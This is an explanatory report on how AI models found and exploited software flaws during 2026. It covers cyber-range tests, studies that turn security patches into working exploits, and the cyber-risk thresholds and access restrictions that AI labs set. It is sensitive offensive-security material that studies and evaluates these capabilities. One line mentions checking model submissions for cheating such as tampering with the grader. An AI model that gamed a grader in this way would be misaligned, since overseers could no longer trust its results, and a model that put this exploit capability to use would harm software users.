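The FreeBSD and Linux results suggest that defences made much of the difference. Both systems contained flaws that the model could reach over a network. It exploited them where the usual protections were missing and failed where several protections worked together. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to lose much of its value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and many copies of it can run at once.

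### What a $50 discovery costs

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, which is known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines repeatedly over a network, but not take control of them. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

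If each run costs $c$ and finds a given flaw with chance $p$, then the expected cost of finding it is

$$\text{cost per find} = \frac{c}{p}$$

At $20 a run and one success in 1,000 runs, the expected cost of a success is $20,000, at least 400 times the price of the successful run. This estimate is rough because one success in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The expected cost could therefore be as low as $3,600 or as high as $800,000.

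Attributing the whole $20,000 to one flaw also somewhat overstates its cost, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 others, the average cost would be about $490 per finding. But that average combines the crash, the most serious flaw of the batch, with many lesser ones, and it excludes the work of the people who checked and reported the findings. The same reasoning applies to FFmpeg, where several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and turned up several important flaws.

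An attacker doing this calculation would add the cost of writing an exploit, then divide the total by the chance that an exploit is possible. Several thousand scans had produced no exploit for attacking Linux remotely, so the cost of one can't be calculated this way.

### After the exploit

An exploit usually gets an attacker into only one machine, and the rest of the attack happens inside the network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on these later steps in *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent has to move from machine to machine.

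One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

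The product formula can be used to estimate the model's reliability per step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require a success rate of about 96% per step. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double the chance to about 60%. These figures are only rough because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry many of them.

The simulated network was an easy target. It had no security staff trying to stop the attack, it lacked common defensive tools, and agents started with access to it. Agents were also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

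Anthropic's tests ended with an exploit, while AISI's began after someone had gained entry, so the two sets of tests cover different parts of the attack chain. Multiplying their success rates would not give the chance of a complete attack, because the targets were different and an exploit could alert the defenders before the next step.

The April version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version, but with so few attempts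 the increase could easily be luck.

AISI also has a set of shorter tasks that test single skills, such as taking apart a compiled program. It uses them to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well above that trend. It is unclear how far above, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

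### A network with no planted way in

By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI needed harder ranges, so it spent five months building one called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and lacked the weak route that their designers had included for the agent to find.

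On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run:

| Model | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
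| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median, a better guide, was 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models ran experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

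The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 70%. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do.

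The missing security team may be the most important of these differences, because GPT-6 Astra seems better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at getting through a network but hardly any better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

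### The false alarms nobody had counted

The dispute over Mythos Preview began within days of the announcement. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 17 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. The company had listed its best finds but had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Independent researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real flaw but also reported convincing, nonexistent ones in corrected code. If Mythos Preview did the same, skilled people would still have to sort through its output.

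Schneier and Lie wanted to know the rate of false alarms in everything the model produced. Anthropic's main figure at the time instead measured how well the model rated the severity of flaws. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

By May 22, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms and, in a small number of cases, Anthropic itself had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). False alarms in that sample were far less common than the critics had feared.

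Sampling error is negligible with 1,752 reports. The bigger uncertainty is whether the assessed reports resembled the others. If reviewers took the clearest cases first, the remaining 4,450 will contain a higher share of false alarms. The sample also excludes the nearly 17,000 findings with lower ratings and anything the final checking agent had already discarded. The model's raw rate of false alarms, which Schneier and Lie had asked about, is therefore still unknown.

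The 90.6% also does not show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. Anthropic described one exploit from the scan, but one example is not enough to calculate a success rate. That exploit used a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A count of reports also cannot show how many flaws the model missed.

In the larger sample, the reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. Nearly a third of the real findings were less serious than the model had rated them. These results are somewhat at odds with the 89% agreement that Anthropic had reported in April, although the earlier sample was much smaller and the two figures measure slightly different things.

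### What maintainers made of the reports

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier objected that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that the company was still asking people to trust it. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had a fix. Anthropic had already given reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, it had probably missed some fixes that were never announced, and several overloaded maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

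Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures nearly five months after the project began. The total had grown to 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger. Of these, maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic listed another 245 as withdrawn. Withdrawals outnumbered fixes, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim, by then, that 91.4% of its assessed findings were real.

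The ledger doesn't establish what share of the findings are real. If every withdrawn or duplicate finding was false, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the findings still awaiting a decision are real, to 91%, if all of them are. The top figure is close to Anthropic's. The true share is probably much nearer the top of that range, because maintainers can leave a real flaw unfixed for months. But the records are inconsistent. Anthropic's own dashboard counted 421 fixes, more than twice the number in the ledger.

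Of the findings in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, though they may also have some interest in calling its flaws minor. The independent reviewers' figure of 62.4% in May supports the maintainers' lower ratings, so the model probably overrates its findings.

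Some owners of the software reacted much more warmly. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with the model and thought it raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written reports as unwanted slop, but now the bugs were suddenly very good. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 in its earlier work with Opus 4.6. It also used other AI models, so the increase can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone.

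At curl, by contrast, only one of Mythos Preview's five reports identified a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five reports are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but a low rate is not surprising in such heavily tested code.

### Could a smaller model have done it?

Another objection is that the flaws are real but finding them may not have required a special model. Schneier and Lie reported that the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. By May, Schneier had gone further and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

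Part of this is well supported. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, half a year before Mythos Preview, agents could already find, prove and fix real flaws without human help. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

But anyone who repeats a published example already knows that the program contains a flaw worth finding. Agents had the same advantage in the 2024 tests in which they weren't given a description of the flaw. Anthropic's agents had to search thousands of files without knowing whether there was such a flaw. A fairer comparison would give the small models all of OpenBSD and count both the real flaws they find and their false alarms.

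The objection also applies much more to finding flaws than to exploiting them. On the 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, but it achieved ten full takeovers while Opus 4.6 achieved none. Anthropic's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine had shown a similar split between triggering flaws and exploiting them. AISLE may well be right that cheap models can recognise many of the same flaws. If so, more people could find them, but that would not give those people a working attack.

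Schneier and Lie also doubted how well the model would handle software unlike anything in its training. Browsers and the Linux kernel are among the most discussed programs in the world, while the code in medical devices or a regional bank is obscure. They expect the model, working alone, to do worst on obscure code, but think an attacker who knows such a system well could make up the difference. The clinics' booking program would be obscure too, but few experts have ever searched a program like that, so its remaining flaws may be much easier to find than those in Firefox. The April and May figures can't show which effect is stronger, because Anthropic mostly scanned projects that much of the internet depends on.

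## June to October 2026: turning security patches into exploits

In most earlier tests, agents started with either a description of a flaw or code in which nobody had pointed one out. A security patch is a third starting point, because the change shows where the mistake was. Suppose the developers of the clinics' booking program add the missing length check and publish a new version. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the new one rejects names longer than 64 characters, and can guess that the old one accepts them.

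A patch reveals less about a flaw than a good description does. It may be mixed in with hundreds of unrelated changes, and it doesn't show how an attacker could reach the faulty code or whether the flaw would let them control the machine. But it removes much of the search for the flaw, which was the larger obstacle for GPT-4 in 2024. It also points to a mistake that the maintainers considered worth fixing, whereas most of the crashes that agents find on their own never become attacks.

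With closed-source software such as Windows, outsiders normally first see a fix on the day customers can install it. In open-source projects, the fix often appears in the public code days or weeks before the release that contains it. During that time, an agent that works from patches can exploit the flaw even on fully updated machines, although the flaw is no longer a zero-day because the maintainers know about it.

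### How long attackers used to take

Working back from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work, and defenders relied on the delay. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives examples of how long it took. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking products, took about two weeks to appear. The security company Mandiant looked at 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

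WannaCry, the best known of these cases, is the least useful for measuring how long it takes to analyse a patch, because its makers used a US National Security Agency exploit that a group of hackers had leaked about a month after the fix. The 59 days between the fix and the attack mostly show how long many organisations left their machines without the update.

### Eighteen Firefox patches

Anthropic's researchers chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates in the background, and users only have to restart it. Mozilla also releases urgent fixes outside the normal schedule. For the patches in the study, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days, which is fast for the industry.

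The researchers took 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from versions 148 and 149, which came out in February and March 2026. Each model received the changed lines, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and sanitizer builds of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access. The researchers withheld Mozilla's advisory, the original bug report and the maintainers' test for the flaw, any of which might have shown how to trigger it.

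In the first stage, a model had to write a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the fixed one. Six Claude models each had three tries per flaw. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14.

In the second stage, the models received a proof of concept and had to turn it into an exploit. To pass, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine normally cannot reach, and work only on the unpatched version. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other models produced none.

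Mythos Preview was also much more consistent. The researchers gave three models 50 tries at a proof of concept for each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. A reliable model saves an attacker money and time during the patch gap.

### Windows without its source code

Windows patches should be harder to turn into exploits, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers gave each model what an attacker would have on the day of a patch: the compiled files from before and after, Microsoft's short public notice, and aids for reading compiled code. All 21 flaws were local flaws in the Windows kernel, meaning an attacker could use them only from an account on the machine. They dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended.

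The researchers rebuilt each submission and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to give the account full control. A language model then reran the submissions to check for cheating, such as tampering with the grader, and for attacks that used a different flaw.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 proofs of concept. Opus 4.8 produced 15 and Mythos Preview 18, but only Mythos Preview produced any full exploits. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, in which it built the separate pieces of an exploit but could not combine them. The two stronger models compare as follows, with the time for the slowest Windows exploit coming from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026):

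| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Proofs of concept, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| First and last of these | 12 minutes, 3 hours | 31 minutes, under 6 hours |
| Exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Slowest exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |

Each time is the fastest of three tries at a flaw, so someone would have to work on all the patches at once to finish this quickly.

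On Windows, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 18 proofs of concept, or 44%. In its earlier scan of open-source projects, about 1.6% of crashes became full takeovers. Some of the difference comes from the targets and the extra tries. The Windows flaws were also preselected, because Microsoft had already decided that each one let an attacker gain control.

Microsoft also predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely", and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. These proofs of concept only cause crashes, so they don't prove Microsoft's predictions about exploitation wrong. But the model also wrote a full exploit for one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft may have to revise the ratings, which it based on what human researchers can do.

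OpenAI later reported results on a much larger set of flaws. Its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user higher privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This 55% success rate is fairly close to Mythos Preview's 44% on Windows, although the two tests may have given the models different information.

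### What an exploit cost and how much time it left

The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200, or $122 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700:

$$\frac{\$15{,}700}{8} \approx \$1{,}960$$

If the $15,700 doesn't include the first stage, the full cost averages about $2,240 per exploit. Either way, most of the money went toward turning a crash into control of the machine. These averages exclude the researchers' work on the test machines and the grader.

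To see what the speed means for defenders, let $G$ be the patch gap and $T$ the time an attacker needs to write an exploit, both counted from the moment the fix becomes visible. The time left for attacks is

$$W = \max(0,\; G - T)$$

For Firefox, $G$ is 19 days and the slowest of Mythos Preview's exploits took half a day, which leaves 18.5 days. An attacker who needed two weeks, as with Citrix Bleed, would have had five days left, and one who needed a month would have been too late.

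For Windows, the study uses Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that rolls out updates to an organisation's machines in stages. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. The slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours to develop, which leaves attackers about 6.8 days before the rollout reaches that point. At the older pace of two weeks or more, the exploit would have been finished only after the rollout had reached 90%.

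Both gaps are probably longer in practice. The 19 days end when Mozilla releases the fix, but users still have to restart the browser. The seven days end when devices receive the update, but Autopatch doesn't force a restart until day 11. Many organisations are far slower. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for software on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

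The formula also shows that even faster models would make little difference to these targets. Cutting the time to build an exploit from 12 hours to one would add less than half a day to Firefox's 18.5 days. The large change was the drop from weeks to hours, and defenders can now gain much more by shortening the gap.

### What the Anthropic study left out

The Firefox exploits worked on a standalone copy of the JavaScript engine. To take over a real user's computer, an attacker would generally also need to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits worked in a complete copy of Windows Server, but an attacker would first need access to the machine.

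The models were also told which changes to study. A real attacker targeting Firefox before a release would have to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes to its code. Mozilla makes this harder by describing such fixes as ordinary improvements.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now exploit a whole month of patches within an afternoon, but their results support a weaker claim. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws from two months of patches, and it did so within an afternoon only if all the runs went on in parallel. Also, only selected partners had access to the model in June. The public Claude models, which Anthropic tested with their safeguards switched off, wrote a few Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

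The study doesn't cover choosing targets, delivering exploits or avoiding detection, all of which take time and resources. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that one attacker combined some of these steps in August, using AI agents that wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. Across public records, however, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack.

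### An open-weight model against the whole browser

Four months later, the research group Epoch AI removed two of these limits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that anyone can download could attack the complete Firefox browser before users received the fixes. The test used GLM 5.3, which the company Z.ai had released in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks it as the strongest open-weight model for such work.

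KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes how the researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave the model one version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They asked it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work without help. It had to identify the security fixes and choose which flaws to exploit.

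The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. In a real attack, the file might hold saved passwords or the cookies that keep the visitor logged in to websites, so the attacker could log in to some services as the visitor.

GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. This looks like A4 on the autonomy scale, since the researchers chose the target and the model did everything else.

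The patch alone did not always give the model enough to build a working exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of the same experiments, describes an attempt in which the model used a newly fixed memory flaw to read and change data inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the target file. The model went through several crashes and dead ends before it added the remaining stages of the exploit.

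All the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from a patch with a separate zero-day, a flaw that nobody had published. They therefore joined finding flaws to exploiting them, two abilities that earlier studies had tested separately. The researchers reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder.

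Success on all six versions is therefore weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. The versions were 156.0, 157.0 and 158.0, each with one small follow-up release, so neighbouring versions shared nearly all their code. Several of the attacks also depended on the same unpublished flaw. If Mozilla had fixed it in early September, the model might have failed on some versions or taken much longer to find another method of attack.

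The $1,000 also leaves out a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the setting, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who had already done the preparation could attack the next release for roughly $1,000, but one starting from nothing would probably have to spend considerably more.

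Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures are still useful evidence that the Firefox result does not automatically carry over to other browsers.

No provider's safeguards stopped the work. Stricter safeguards might not have helped much in the long run, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without a provider.

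### Faster releases

By June 2026, Mozilla was releasing Firefox's small updates between main versions about once a week instead of about once a month. It also planned to release a new main version every two weeks instead of every month, starting in September, according to Sneddon's *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (2026). TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026) reports that Sylvestre Ledru, a director at Mozilla, called the faster schedule an experiment. By the end of October, both Firefox and Chrome were releasing updates every week, according to Ament and colleagues.

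Epoch AI's experiments covered the first weeks of the new schedule. The six versions were current for about 40 days in total, or just under a week each. An attacker who started on the day of a release and needed 12 to 48 hours would have an exploit ready roughly five or six days before the next version. The faster schedule probably left much less time for attacks than the 19-day gap in Anthropic's study. To eliminate that time, Mozilla would have to release each fix within hours of making it public.

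The patch gap for Windows has a different cause, the delay in installing updates. Microsoft still releases most patches once a month, on the second Tuesday, with exceptions for the most urgent ones. More frequent releases would fix known flaws sooner, but they wouldn't shorten the gap much, because a fix becomes visible only when customers can install it. Microsoft can shorten the gap with hotpatches, which take effect without a restart, but so far it has used them for only some fixes.

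Installing every patch immediately also has drawbacks. Axios reports that companies often test patches first to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. A clinic might accept a few days' risk to avoid losing its booking system on a Monday morning. Medical devices and industrial equipment often have fixed maintenance windows, and their owners may have to wait for the manufacturer.

Keeping fixes secret until release would close the part of the gap that Epoch AI's attacks used. Mozilla already restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs until most users have the update, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). But the models in Anthropic's study succeeded without those reports, because the changed code gave them enough information. Ament and colleagues suggest also keeping a fix's code private until it is ready to ship,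 which would require open-source projects to do some of their most sensitive work out of public view.

Even that may not be enough if people talk about the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents started from only a rough idea of the problem and found an exploit before the patch was public. This is a single anecdote, but if such cases are common, maintainers who quietly warn a few partners about a flaw will have much less time before someone else works it out.

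Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of exploitable flaws would give longer-lasting protection than patching them faster. They recommend moving important components to memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. A memory-safe booking program would not let a long name overwrite neighbouring memory, but it could still show one patient another's record, and the patch for that flaw would reveal its location to attackers just as clearly.

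## April 2025 to November 2026: danger thresholds, restricted access and open-weight models

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, the model that attacked six versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's experiments. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview, a model with similar exploit-writing ability, only to selected partners. AI companies base such restrictions partly on written policies about how much cyber ability makes a model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The policies set different thresholds, and each binds only the company that wrote it.

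### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit cyber thresholds. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model can reach the lower level, High, in two ways. One is "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which requires the model to both find and exploit flaws. The other is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which doesn't require a new flaw, since an attack can also start from an N-day or a stolen password.

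A model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

Phrases like "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warns that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. Mayhem is a good test of the wording because it automated discovery and exploitation in the plain sense, finding new bugs in Debian programs and turning 250 of them into exploits years before language models could. It could fall below High only because those bugs were not "operationally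 relevant" or because the framework excludes dangers that already existed with the tools of about 2021.

The framework's definitions also don't specify how reliably a model must succeed, or at what cost, to meet them. Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit in about one in 175 Firefox attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in nearly three out of four. That difference matters a great deal to an attacker.

The framework requires OpenAI to protect a High model against misuse before releasing it. For a Critical model, protection must begin during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

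### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version dates from February 2026, seems to have no equivalent cyber level. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outline of that version, lists cyber among the risks Anthropic assesses but gives a numerical threshold only for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's system cards report cyber tests separately from the evaluations the policy requires.

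Anthropic still referred to a threshold when it released Fable 5 to the public in June, writing that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It did not define that threshold by particular tasks, so outsiders can't check a new model against it. The looser approach did let Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview in April, about five months before OpenAI first rated a model Critical.

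The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its cyber level as the point where a model gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the document that sets OpenAI's levels, similarly defines cyber risk by how far a model lowers the barriers for attackers or raises the impact of their attacks.

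| Policy and level | Steps of the attack chain | Finding and exploiting together |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, by exploits | Finding to exploiting | Required |
| OpenAI High, by operations | All | Not required |
| OpenAI Critical, by exploits | Finding to exploiting, in many hardened systems | Required |
| OpenAI Critical, by operations | All, from a general goal | Not required |
| Anthropic, third version | No cyber level apparent | Not applicable |
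| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None named | Not required |

A definition based on harm can cover a model that OpenAI's exploit routes would miss because it only helps people attack with known flaws. But such a definition is harder to test. Researchers can check whether a model exploits a new flaw in a browser, but to estimate the extra damage it would cause, they would have to guess how many attackers would use it and what those attackers could have done without it.

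### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

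GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, was also rated High. OpenAI found that it could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. The company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

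By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. As some of the evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, and it also found and used two zero-days.

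Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found new flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits in April had not escaped the sandbox. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can both find flaws and exploit them, but one browser and one operating system do not clearly amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra also fell short of the alternative criterion for Critical in at least one test, Irregular's outside evaluation, where it failed to break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have rated the model cautiously.

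An independent test supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth to an unrelated technical fault. Such outside checks are unusual because, as Lbath and colleagues note, companies mostly judge in-house whether their models have crossed a threshold.

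OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical, the top risk level in its framework. It had delayed parts of the work and strengthened its protections, and it judged the remaining risk low enough. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make that decision on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. The Critical rating slowed the release by weeks. The framework allows a release at that level, though some critics had expected the rating to stop one altogether, and the company still decides by itself when its safeguards are good enough.

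On November 17, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released eight days earlier, has no such label. Anthropic's decisions about the model under its scaling policy concerned biology, misalignment and automated research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Its system card covers cyber in a separate chapter. In practice, Anthropic classifies the model by deciding who may use it without the cyber safeguards.

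### Two versions of one model

By June, Mythos Preview had reached about 150 organisations through Project Glasswing, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). From then on, Anthropic released each new model of this class in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, for approved users.

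Access to Mythos widened over the year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can apply for access through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Security, a product for enterprise subscribers, also uses the model's abilities. TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says organisations doing general software work have no direct way to access Mythos.

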